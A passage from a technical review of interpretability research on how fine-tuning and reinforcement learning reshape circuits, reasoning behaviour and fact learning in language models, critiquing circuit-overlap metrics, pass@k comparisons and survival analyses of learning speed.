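| Add or subtract, up to 200 | 24.9 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| Add or subtract, up to 300 | 18.3 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| Add or subtract, up to 400 | 12.2 | 75.3 | 78.2 |
| Add or subtract, up to 500 | 9.9 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| Multiply or divide | 39.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
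| Continue a sequence | 15.7 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| Evaluate a function | 32.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

The rank is the number of columns in LoRA's matrix B, so a higher rank gives the training more numbers to adjust.

These gains are far larger than the 16 points in the box experiments. But before fine-tuning, Pythia already got almost half of the easiest sums right, which it would rarely do by guessing. The function task also has a shortcut, because each question lists the function's first few values. Given y = 5x + 201 and the values 206, 211 and 216, a model can reach 221 by continuing the sequence, adding 5 again. The experiments therefore test weak or unreliable capabilities more than absent ones.

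### Scoring connections instead of heads

Path patching takes a lot of manual work because the researcher decides at each step where to look next. Wang and colleagues used a faster, automatic method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. Each component can receive input from every earlier one, so 100 components could have up to 4,950 edges.

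Patching every edge in turn would take one run of the model per edge. EAP-IG estimates all the effects together, using a clean question, such as 12 + 7, and a corrupted version, such as 12 − 7. The score of an edge is

| (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(e_k) |,

where e_clean and e_corr are the activations that pass along the edge for each question. L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L(e_k) shows how sharply the loss responds to a small change in the activation, and the sum runs over m = 5 points on the way from one question to the other.

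For example, suppose the activation is a single number that goes from 2 to 5, and the five gradients are 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Their average is 0.1, so the score is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. An older version of the method uses the gradient at only one point. If that were the first point, the score would be zero and the method would miss the edge.

Wang and colleagues kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores at each of 11 checkpoints, from the base model to the end of training. They needed more edges than earlier researchers, who had reached 85% faithfulness with 1% to 2% of edges on simpler tasks. Faithfulness stayed above 80% on most tasks. The lowest figure among the main tasks was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction in the base model.

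### Most nodes stay while many edges change

To measure how much a circuit changes, they defined a change rate:

Δ_S = (1/n) Σ (Δs_{t→t+1} / S₀) × 100%.

Here n is the number of intervals between checkpoints, Δs_{t→t+1} is the number of nodes (or edges) that change during one interval, and S₀ is the number in the initial circuit. For example, suppose a circuit starts with 50 nodes and 1,000 edges, and that 4 nodes and 200 edges change in the first interval and 2 nodes and 100 edges change in the second. The rate for nodes is the average of 8% and 4%, or 6%, and the rate for edges is the average of 20% and 10%, or 15%.

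In Pythia-1.4B, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The changes shrank as training went on and accuracy levelled off. Most of the edges added or removed were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed very little. Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning, with two other methods that train few parameters, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B trained on addition and subtraction. OPT-6.7B, the largest model, had the highest rates of change.

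The difference between nodes and edges comes partly from how they are counted. A node belongs to the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and loses 19 of them, that counts as 19 changed edges and no changed nodes. Almost any disturbance, including random noise in the scores, would therefore change edges more than nodes.

The change rate also counts temporary changes, so it can be high even if the final circuit is identical to the first. If 100 of the 1,000 edges drop out in the first interval and return in the second, the rate is 10%. Edges that score close to the 5% cut-off could easily drop out and return like this. The researchers directly compared the circuits before and after training, and their diagrams show many added and deleted edges, but they give no overall figure for the difference.

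Still, the changes seem to carry some information. The researchers found the five layers whose edges changed most, then ran LoRA with larger matrices in those layers. This reached 92.2% on the sequence task, compared with 81.7% for five randomly chosen layers. On multiplication and division the gap was only half a point. Part of the gap on the sequence task may come from the learning rate, because the layers that changed most were trained at twice the rate of the others, and the researchers do not give the rate for the randomly chosen layers.

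This result conflicts less with Chen and colleagues' work than it first appears to. Chen and colleagues chose components for their role in arithmetic, whereas Wang and colleagues chose layers based on what had changed during training, which a developer can learn only by first fine-tuning the model.

### Does the contrast come from strength?

The three main studies of fine-tuning and circuits differ in almost every respect.

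| | Boxes | Names | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-7B | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B, OPT-6.7B |
| Accuracy before training | 66% | About 98% | 10% to 47% for Pythia-1.4B |
| Training data | Conversations or arithmetic | The task itself | The task itself |
| Way of finding circuits | Path patching | Path patching | EAP-IG |
| What the researchers compared | Heads and the information they carry | Heads and their roles | Share of nodes and edges that change |

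Any of these differences could explain why one study reports amplification and another reports new circuits. The last one worries me because the studies measured different things. The studies of boxes and names tested what the heads do, while the arithmetic study measured which connections rank in the top 5%. Neither group ran the other's test. A count of connections in the GPT-2 trained on names might also have shown heavy rewiring, and tests of what the heads do in Pythia might have shown that they kept their old roles.

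Wang and colleagues say that earlier work found only small additions to circuits. That fits the study of names better than the study of boxes, in which most of the heads in Goat's circuit were not in the base model's circuit. So their contrast between arithmetic and the earlier work is partly a contrast with the study of names alone.

Two results tentatively support the strength of the pretrained capability as the explanation. Chhabra and colleagues used EAP-IG on the task with years and found that the circuit after training resembled the one earlier researchers had found in GPT-2, though they did not count the edges that changed. Chen and colleagues found that circuits change less on mastered tasks. Their finding comes from a single procedure, so it is better evidence than the contrast between separate studies, but only about the amount of change.

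The five versions of addition and subtraction would also make a useful comparison, since they share the same model, operations and method but have starting accuracies from 47% down to 10%. If the strength of the pretrained capability matters, edges should change more as the numbers get larger. Wang and colleagues report that the edges became more concentrated with larger numbers, but they do not relate the change rate to the starting accuracy.

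They also did not run Pythia's original circuit inside the trained model, as the other two groups did with theirs. If the old edges alone reproduced most of the 97% accuracy on small sums, amplification would be the better description, no matter how many edges had crossed the cut-off. If they reproduced little of it, the case for a new mechanism would be much stronger.

### Circuits in a model that gets the answer wrong

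Before fine-tuning, Pythia got 82% of the sums up to 300 wrong, yet EAP-IG still found a circuit for them. It will always find one, because there is always a top-scoring 5% of edges. High faithfulness doesn't show that the circuit computes the sums, since a circuit can also be faithful to a model that merely produces a plausible number.

Wang and colleagues responded to this worry by testing what they call robustness. They altered between 10% and 90% of the questions, for example by turning 7 + 12 into 7 + 15, and extracted the circuit again. They compared the two circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43. They did this for Pythia before and after training, and for a network of the same design with random weights. The circuits in both versions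 of Pythia were much more stable than those in the random network.

This rules out the worst possibility, that EAP-IG returns an equally arbitrary set of edges for any network. Pretraining evidently gave Pythia some stable way of handling these questions. But a network with random weights is a weak control, because it has learned nothing. The stable edges might detect digits or signal that a number should come next, without computing a sum. A stricter control would use the same pretrained model on an unrelated task and check whether the circuit differs.

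### How far to trust overlap

Li and Subramani (2026) ran that kind of control in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each question they kept the top 10% of components, counting each attention head and each MLP as one component. A task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half of its 1,000 questions.

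The circuits found with EAP-IG were consistent, with 89% of the components for a single question belonging to the task's circuit in the median case. But they were hardly specific to the task. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which means they would share about 72% of their components if they were the same size. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. In the two Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical.

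Most of the shared components were MLPs, which probably do general work that every task needs. If unrelated tasks share most of their nodes, then one half of the arithmetic result, that most of the same nodes appear before and after fine-tuning, is weak evidence that the mechanism survived. This objection applies less to the box study, which compared only heads and also tested what information they carried.

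Li and Subramani disabled the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this harmed the task itself no more than the others. But disabling the components specific to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Component-level circuits may therefore be more informative about arithmetic than about most other skills.

Smaller units make circuits more specific but less consistent. When the researchers built circuits from individual neurons, disabling a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than disabling another task's. But only about 4% of the neurons for a typical question belonged to the task's circuit. This study does not measure edges separately, but in the arithmetic study, the circuit for adding and subtracting shared 51 of its 100 highest-scoring edges with the circuit for multiplying and dividing. Because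 related tasks can share this many edges, an edge count is hard to judge without a baseline of this kind.

The choice of method matters even more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani repeated their work with relevance patching, a similar technique that computes the gradients differently. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, which is lower than the overlap between the circuits one method found for two different tasks. Comparing the three fine-tuning studies is riskier still, because it means comparing circuits from path patching with circuits from EAP-IG.

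Noise in the scores adds to the problem. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the whole search on 100 new samples of questions from the same dataset and found circuits that varied greatly. Approximations in methods like EAP-IG caused some of the variation, but scores from exact patching also varied widely from one question to the next. Méloux et al. recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable their circuits are.

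Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of the instability to how EAP-IG averages gradients, which assumes that the activation changes evenly between the two questions. Suppose the activation moves from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the gradient is 0 in the first step and 1 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, but the score should be 0 because the activation moved only while the gradient was 0. Their corrected version multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moved in that step. The resulting circuits were at least as stable across samples, and often more stable.

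The correction does not address the effect of prompt wording. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. A circuit found with one wording may not be the one the model uses with another. The arithmetic study uses a fixed wording for each task, so its circuits may describe how Pythia answers that kind of prompt rather than how it does arithmetic in general.

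These findings suggest that the edge change rate lacks a baseline. Before interpreting a 15% change as reorganisation, a researcher would want to know how much an unchanged model's circuit differs between two samples of questions. Wang and colleagues had most of what they needed for this in their robustness check, but they did not compare the two measurements.

Evidence from pretraining suggests that a stable circuit need not be a sign of ability. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an openly released model, through ten checkpoints of a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. This time they measured the share of each question's circuit made up of components that appeared for at least 95% of the task's questions. This share was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and then fell. The model could do hardly any of the tasks at that early stage, and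 it was close to chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks for most of the run. This makes it more likely that the stable circuits in Pythia, which had not been trained for arithmetic, reflected general processing.

The end of the run resembled fine-tuning, with developers training the model on about 51 billion tokens of curated data while lowering the learning rate. Accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects. Consistency rose to between 30% and 33% on the colour task but fell to 7% on indirect object identification, and the researchers mention no clear shift for addition. Large gains in ability therefore came with no single pattern of change in the circuits. The sample is one small model with only 272 components, so disabling even a few at random does a lot of damage. Researchers who track how circuits drift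 during reinforcement learning have the same difficulty telling a new mechanism from a new ranking of old components.

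## Reasoning and specialist models compared with their base models

Companies usually fine-tune models to build products, such as classifiers for malicious code and models that reason through mathematics problems. In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared several such models with the models they were fine-tuned from. Few of these studies establish both how good the starting model was and what changed inside it. Some also start from a chat model that its developers had already fine-tuned, which isn't a base model in the strict sense.

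### A classifier for malicious scripts

In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) examined how Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a language model specialised for cybersecurity, labels PowerShell scripts as malicious or benign. PowerShell is a command language that both administrators and attackers use. Harmless scripts often contain suspicious-looking commands, so Fetterman paired each malicious script with a benign one from the same family of commands.

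In a test on 74 of these pairs, Foundation-Sec labelled all 148 scripts correctly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general chat model of the same size and design, scored 95.3%, or about seven mistakes, most of them false alarms. So a model without the specialist training was already strong at this task, and if the hypothesis is right, the specialist should use much the same mechanism.

Fetterman looked for that mechanism with 293 pairs. On average, Foundation-Sec favoured "malicious" over "benign" by a margin of 4.71. Patching four attention heads in layer 12 cut the margin to 0.89 and changed the label in 87 pairs. Patching a narrower route, from one head in layer 0 to three of those four heads, cut it to 1.10. Disabling the four heads and a fifth had a smaller effect, lowering the margin by 2.17, so other components can evidently produce part of the margin.

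Llama relies on the same head in layer 0 and on heads in the same late layer, but it uses more heads overall. On 74 pairs, patching the narrow route changed 24 labels in Foundation-Sec and 11 in Llama, while patching a broader set of heads changed about 25 in Foundation-Sec and 36 in Llama. Fetterman concludes that specialist training concentrated an inherited route in fewer heads and tied it to particular tokens, such as certain command names.

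The resulting classifier is accurate but brittle. It missed some malicious scripts after Fetterman changed their wording without changing what they do, while Llama missed none of them. In the misses Fetterman traced, the inherited heads still carried evidence that the script was malicious, but MLPs had changed how the model used that evidence and reversed its effect. The inherited capability therefore survived under a learned adjustment, as it would under a wrapper. But the adjustment seems to be spread over the MLPs of the first 13 layers, so it is not the small, localised change that "thin wrapper" implies.

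Foundation-Sec and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B, although Fetterman calls the Instruct model the base model. Foundation-Sec's developers continued pretraining on security texts and then tuned the model to follow instructions, while Meta tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately for chat. A route that both models share probably comes from Llama 3.1 8B, but either line of training could have caused the differences. For example, Meta's tuning may have spread the route out. Running the same tests on the original Llama 3.1 8B would help show which training caused the differences.

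The causal tests also can't explain the gain in accuracy, because Fetterman kept only pairs with correct labels at the start. This makes the effects of patching easier to interpret but leaves out the scripts on which specialist training improved accuracy.

### Two ways to train the same model

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used both methods to teach science questions to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. They found each version's circuit by training a mask over its attention heads, much as Prakash and colleagues did for the boxes.

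At low accuracy on the new task, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning disturbed the original circuit about equally. As accuracy rose, supervised fine-tuning disturbed it more, and at peak performance reinforcement learning retained 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit. The supervised model kept about 52% of the original circuit's heads, and the reinforcement-learning model kept about 68%. The supervised model also lost more of its earlier abilities.

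These percentages, like the edge counts in the arithmetic study, need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, because the original circuit contains 297 of the model's 576 heads. A random set of heads the size of the supervised model's circuit (about 265) would contain 46% of the original circuit, and one the size of the reinforcement-learning model's circuit (about 296) would contain 51%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore kept about 6 percentage points more of the original circuit than chance, and reinforcement learning kept about 17 more. Either supervised training replaced most of the circuit, or the mask's selection among heads that do similar work is somewhat arbitrary.

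Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that how necessary a head was before training did not predict how its mask value changed. They measured necessity as the drop in the probability of the right answer when they disrupted the head. The correlation between necessity and the change in mask value was −0.125 for supervised fine-tuning, which is too weak to distinguish from zero, and 0.022 for reinforcement learning. So even if a strong capability tends to survive as a whole, a head's importance to the old behaviour doesn't seem to protect it from change.

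Reinforcement learning also changed the model's outputs more than supervised fine-tuning did, but it changed the circuit less. Comparing only the answers before and after training would therefore have wrongly suggested that reinforcement learning changed the circuit more.

The study doesn't report how well the model answered science questions before training, so it can't relate the amount of change to the strength of the starting capability. The comparison between methods is also hard to interpret, because reinforcement learning is described as continuing from the supervised model, while the plots show both methods starting from the intact original circuit.

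### What a base model can do in many attempts

Reinforcement learning has become a standard way to train models that reason at length before they answer. For mathematics and code, a program can check each answer and give the reward. If such training turns a wrong answer into a right one, the base model may have lacked the ability, or may have had it but rarely used it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these cases with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

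pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@100 of more than 99%.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0%.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
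| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it gets one attempt, and the base model is far better if it gets 256.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of samples. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

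A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. Programming problems showed the same crossover, and they are harder to pass by luck because the code has to pass a set of tests.

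*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with its most likely answer before reinforcement learning but got right afterward. When sampled randomly, the base model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved each one at least once in 64 samples. Much of the gain from short training came from better answer formatting. Another 2,000 training steps brought a modest gain in reasoning, from 30.0% to 40.8% on a lenient score.

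These results are consistent with amplification, since training made the model more often use solutions it already produced some of the time. But they only cover what the model writes, so they don't show that the trained model reaches a solution by the same internal process as the base model.

### Steering a base model to reason

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal workings of nine reasoning models, which it calls thinking models, with those of their base models. Four were trained with reinforcement learning alone, and four by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained on reasoning demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

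The researchers sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations. They then built a hybrid model that writes an answer as follows.

1. The base model and the thinking model each predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
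2. If they disagree, the thinking model's activations determine which category of reasoning fits.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

The score is the share of the thinking model's gain that the hybrid recovers:

(hybrid − base) / (thinking − base).

On GSM8K, one 7-billion-parameter base model scored 71.5%, the hybrid 90.7% and the thinking model 93.4%, so the hybrid recovered 19.2 of the 21.9 points between the base and thinking models, or 88% of the gap. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the average share of the gap recovered was about 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The table gives the results for MATH500, which has harder problems.

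| Base model | Training | Base accuracy (%) | Accuracy after training (%) | Share of gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 58.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 87.6 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 93.4 | 5.7 |
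| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 94.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 97.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation also changes the behaviours themselves. Teaching a model when to use existing behaviours is a form of amplification.

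The three rows for Qwen2.5-32B are the most useful for testing the hypothesis, because the base model is the same in each. All three thinking models ended above 95%, but the hybrid recovered 60% of the gain for the model trained with reinforcement learning and about 15% for the other two. The strength of the base model can't explain that difference.

Base accuracy also does not predict recovery within either kind of training. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, the two weakest had the highest recovery on MATH500, though the smallest had only 9 points to gain. Among the distilled models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the highest starting accuracy and almost no recovery. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already contain more of the teacher's reasoning behaviours. If so, test accuracy is a poor measure of the capability that matters here.

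The choice of vector matters. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain, a randomly chosen category recovered 20% to 28%, and random vectors made the base model worse. But the base model has help in the hybrid, because the thinking model runs beside it and determines when to intervene, which is what training is supposed to have taught. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery is ambiguous, since it could mean that distillation built something new or that their vectors failed to capture what was already there.

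Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a sign of reuse in one of the distilled pairs in the table, Llama-3.1-8B and its thinking version. They studied backtracking, in which a model stops, often with a word like "wait", and tries another approach. They ran the base model on text that the thinking model had written, averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted its average activations over the text. Adding the resulting vector to the thinking model's activations made it backtrack much more often. The same vector had no such effect on the base model.

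The base model already had a signal that the thinking model uses for backtracking, but it didn't use the signal that way. This is closer to a new mechanism that takes an old representation as its input than to a wrapper or amplification. That would explain how Ward and colleagues could find reuse in a pair for which the hybrid recovered almost nothing. They present the result as an existence proof from one model. The signal was often present without backtracking, and backtracking sometimes occurred without the signal, so the signal is at most one part of the mechanism.

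### Problems that the starting model never solved

If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. It may still help indirectly, if what a model learns on easier problems carries over. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a dispute between Yue and colleagues and ProRL, a 2025 study, over how often this happens. ProRL argues that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling.

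*MATH-Beyond* (2025) introduced a benchmark of problems that base models fail on, and scored the trained models at pass@1024. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved only modestly more of them. The paper attributes this mainly to the models failing to find the right approach through exploration, and less to base models being unable to learn. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that, in the worst case, a method learning only from whether final answers are right may need exponentially many checks to improve much on the base model.

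Training on solutions from another source avoids this difficulty. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model outperformed its base model at every k they tested. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) trained two chat models on 1,800 chemistry problems with solutions written by GPT-5. On 600 test problems, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 66.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 32.8% to 58.3% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The trained Olmo model also had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k compared. On some problems that the starting model failed in every sample, the success rate rose to as much as 67.2%.

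The problems the model "never" solved may be ones it solves rarely. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average will fail 64 times in a row about 27% of the time, and there may be many such cases among 600 problems. Picking out the largest improvements afterwards also favours lucky results. The gap in pass@k over the whole test is therefore better evidence than the 67.2% figure. The gap shows that this training did more than make the model's existing solutions more frequent.

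The result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues on reinforcement learning, because the chemistry came from outside the model, in GPT-5's solutions. Karan and colleagues did not look inside the network either, so the trained model may have a new mechanism, or it may combine steps it could already do, such as counting atoms and adding their weights, in an order it had rarely used.

The method still depends on what the starting model can do, because it rewrites the expert solutions into a form the model is more likely to produce. The model is given GPT-5's solution and rewrites its own version from a randomly chosen point. The procedure keeps the new version if the model would have been more likely to write it without help, then repeats the process. Ideally, the procedure would sample only the model's own correct solutions, in proportion to how likely the model was to write each one. If the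 model solves a problem with probability Z per attempt, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this ideal distribution from the model's usual one is −log₂ Z bits. That is one bit for a problem it solves half the time and ten bits for one it solves once in 1,024 attempts.

A weaker starting capability thus requires a larger change in what the model writes, but not necessarily in the circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the two changes can move in opposite directions.

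The rewriting has to suit the model being trained. Qwen scored 57.3% on the chemistry test after training on solutions rewritten for Olmo, 61.8% with GPT-5's original solutions, and 66.0% with solutions rewritten for Qwen itself. The chemistry was the same in all three cases, so how much Qwen learned depended partly on how probable the text already was under the model.

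## Predicting which facts a model learns fastest

Qwen's chemistry results compare whole training sets, but researchers can run a finer test on individual facts. They can measure how well a model recalls each fact before fine-tuning, then check whether this predicts how soon the model learns it during fine-tuning.

### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples, and recorded the most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts.

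| Category | The model's most likely answer | Random samples | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right in every prompt | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right in some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Wrong in every prompt | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Wrong in every prompt | Always wrong | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on new questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones.

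By epoch 50 it had learned everything, and this did harm. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula for accuracy on questions outside the training data:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned).

If half of the data is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula predicts 40.6%. Once the model has also learned the unknown half, the prediction falls to 36.4%.

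Accuracy also depended on which kind of known fact the models were trained on. Models trained on HighlyKnown facts correctly answered 60.1% of the MaybeKnown test questions, and models trained on MaybeKnown facts correctly answered 69.9%. The test facts were not in the training data, so the extra correct answers must have come from pretraining. No training set raised accuracy on Unknown test questions above 3.2%. Fine-tuning could therefore bring out facts the model had partly learned in pretraining, but it could not supply facts missing from both pretraining and the new data.

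### Latent knowledge of medical codes

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, made the prediction more precise by timing how quickly a model learned each fact. They used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of 18,961 abnormalities seen in human disease, each with its own code. The code for ataxia, or poor coordination, is HP:0001251. A model can't work out the code from the name, so it has to memorise the pair.

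They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 of these pairs for 20 epochs with LoRA, wording each question in five ways. Beforehand, they sampled 50 of the model's answers for each term. If at least one was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of that code, even if its most likely answer was wrong. Lucky guesses can't account for much of this knowledge, because 50 random picks from the whole catalogue would hit the right code for about 2 of the 800 terms.

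Before training, the model gave the right code for 2.8% of the terms. After 20 epochs the figure was 71.9%.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, to study how quickly the model learned each fact. They recorded the first epoch at which the model gave the right code. If the model never did so within 20 epochs, they counted the fact as taking longer than 20, since dropping it would make learning look faster than it was.

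The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn codes it had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 epochs to learn the others. The real gap is wider, because about 30% of the codes without latent knowledge were still unlearned when training stopped. Among the codes with latent knowledge, those the model got right in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 epoch on average, and those it got right less often took 3.4.

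The average of 1.0 is suspiciously low. The model can't learn a fact before the first epoch ends, and some of these facts took several epochs, so others must have counted as learned at epoch 0. The group therefore probably included codes that the model already gave correctly before training, which would make part of the gradient trivial. The journal version, *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026), avoids this problem by limiting latent knowledge to facts that the model got wrong at the start. It reports a starting accuracy of 1.1% (9 of 800 codes) and still finds that the model learned facts with latent knowledge more efficiently.

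According to the preprint, the model learned 98.4% of the codes with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. Since the overall average was 71.9%, only about 60 of the 800 terms can have had latent knowledge. (The preprint's discussion gives the two shares as 100% and 60%, which would imply about 240 terms and doesn't fit the average learning times.) So about nine in ten of the codes that the model knew at the end came from the group without latent knowledge. The model learned codes more slowly when it had no detectable latent knowledge of them, but it still learned most of them.

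### Reading the hazard ratios

A hazard is the rate at which the model learns the facts it has not yet learned. A hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. If the ratio is 2.7, then in the short stretch of training it takes the model to learn 1% of the remaining facts in one group, it learns about 2.7% of the remaining facts in the other.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimated the ratio for latent knowledge together with ratios for three measures of how often the fact appears in medical sources, so each ratio is calculated with the other measures held fixed.

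| Predictor | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | 2.72 | 1.98 to 3.73 |
| Number of diseases that curators have linked to the term | 2.42 | 2.06 to 2.85 |
| Frequency of the code in medical articles | 1.44 | 1.08 to 1.93 |
| Frequency of the term in medical articles | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.04 |

The reported ratio for latent knowledge is 2.6 in the abstract and text but 2.72 in the table, a difference well inside the margin of error.

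A bigger problem is that the method assumes the ratio stays constant throughout training, and their own tests showed that it doesn't. The model learned codes with latent knowledge fastest around epoch 2 and had finished learning them by epoch 10, but it was still learning the others at epoch 20. The 2.72 figure is therefore an average over the whole run, and the advantage at any given epoch may have been much larger or smaller.

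They also call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but the table doesn't establish this. The ratio for latent knowledge compares facts that have it with facts that don't, while the other ratios show the effect of moving up by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between terms. Two terms that differ by two standard deviations in the number of linked diseases would have a ratio of 2.42², or about 5.9. The predictors also overlap, because the language model is more likely to have latent knowledge of a fact that appears often in medical text. Their ratios therefore depend on how the statistical model divides the shared effect between them.

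Frequency can also mislead. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025), a preprint on the same kind of task, suggests that fine-tuning works best for terms of middling frequency. The rarest terms are hard to learn, and gains level off for the most popular facts. A study that measured only improvement could therefore find the smallest benefit where prior knowledge is strongest, even if the model learns those facts fastest.

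### Effects on facts outside the training data

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi ran a second experiment with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes and their products do. They trained the model on 400 codes and held back another 400. The model initially got 379 of the held-back codes wrong, and it got 22 of those (5.8%) right at some point during training.

Nearly all of this small gain was in facts with latent knowledge. The model had latent knowledge of about 40 of the held-back codes, and the hazard ratio was 13.67, with a wide interval (4.39 to 42.59) because there were few events. The training data did not contain these codes, so the model must have had them already, and training on similar questions made it more likely to produce them.

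Spread of this kind depends on whether the facts share a pattern. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, compared arbitrary codes with gene symbols, which are designed to resemble the gene's name, such as TP53 for "tumor protein p53". Training on some gene names and symbols improved the model on names it had not been trained on. Training on arbitrary codes produced little such improvement, since the code for one term doesn't help predict the code for another.

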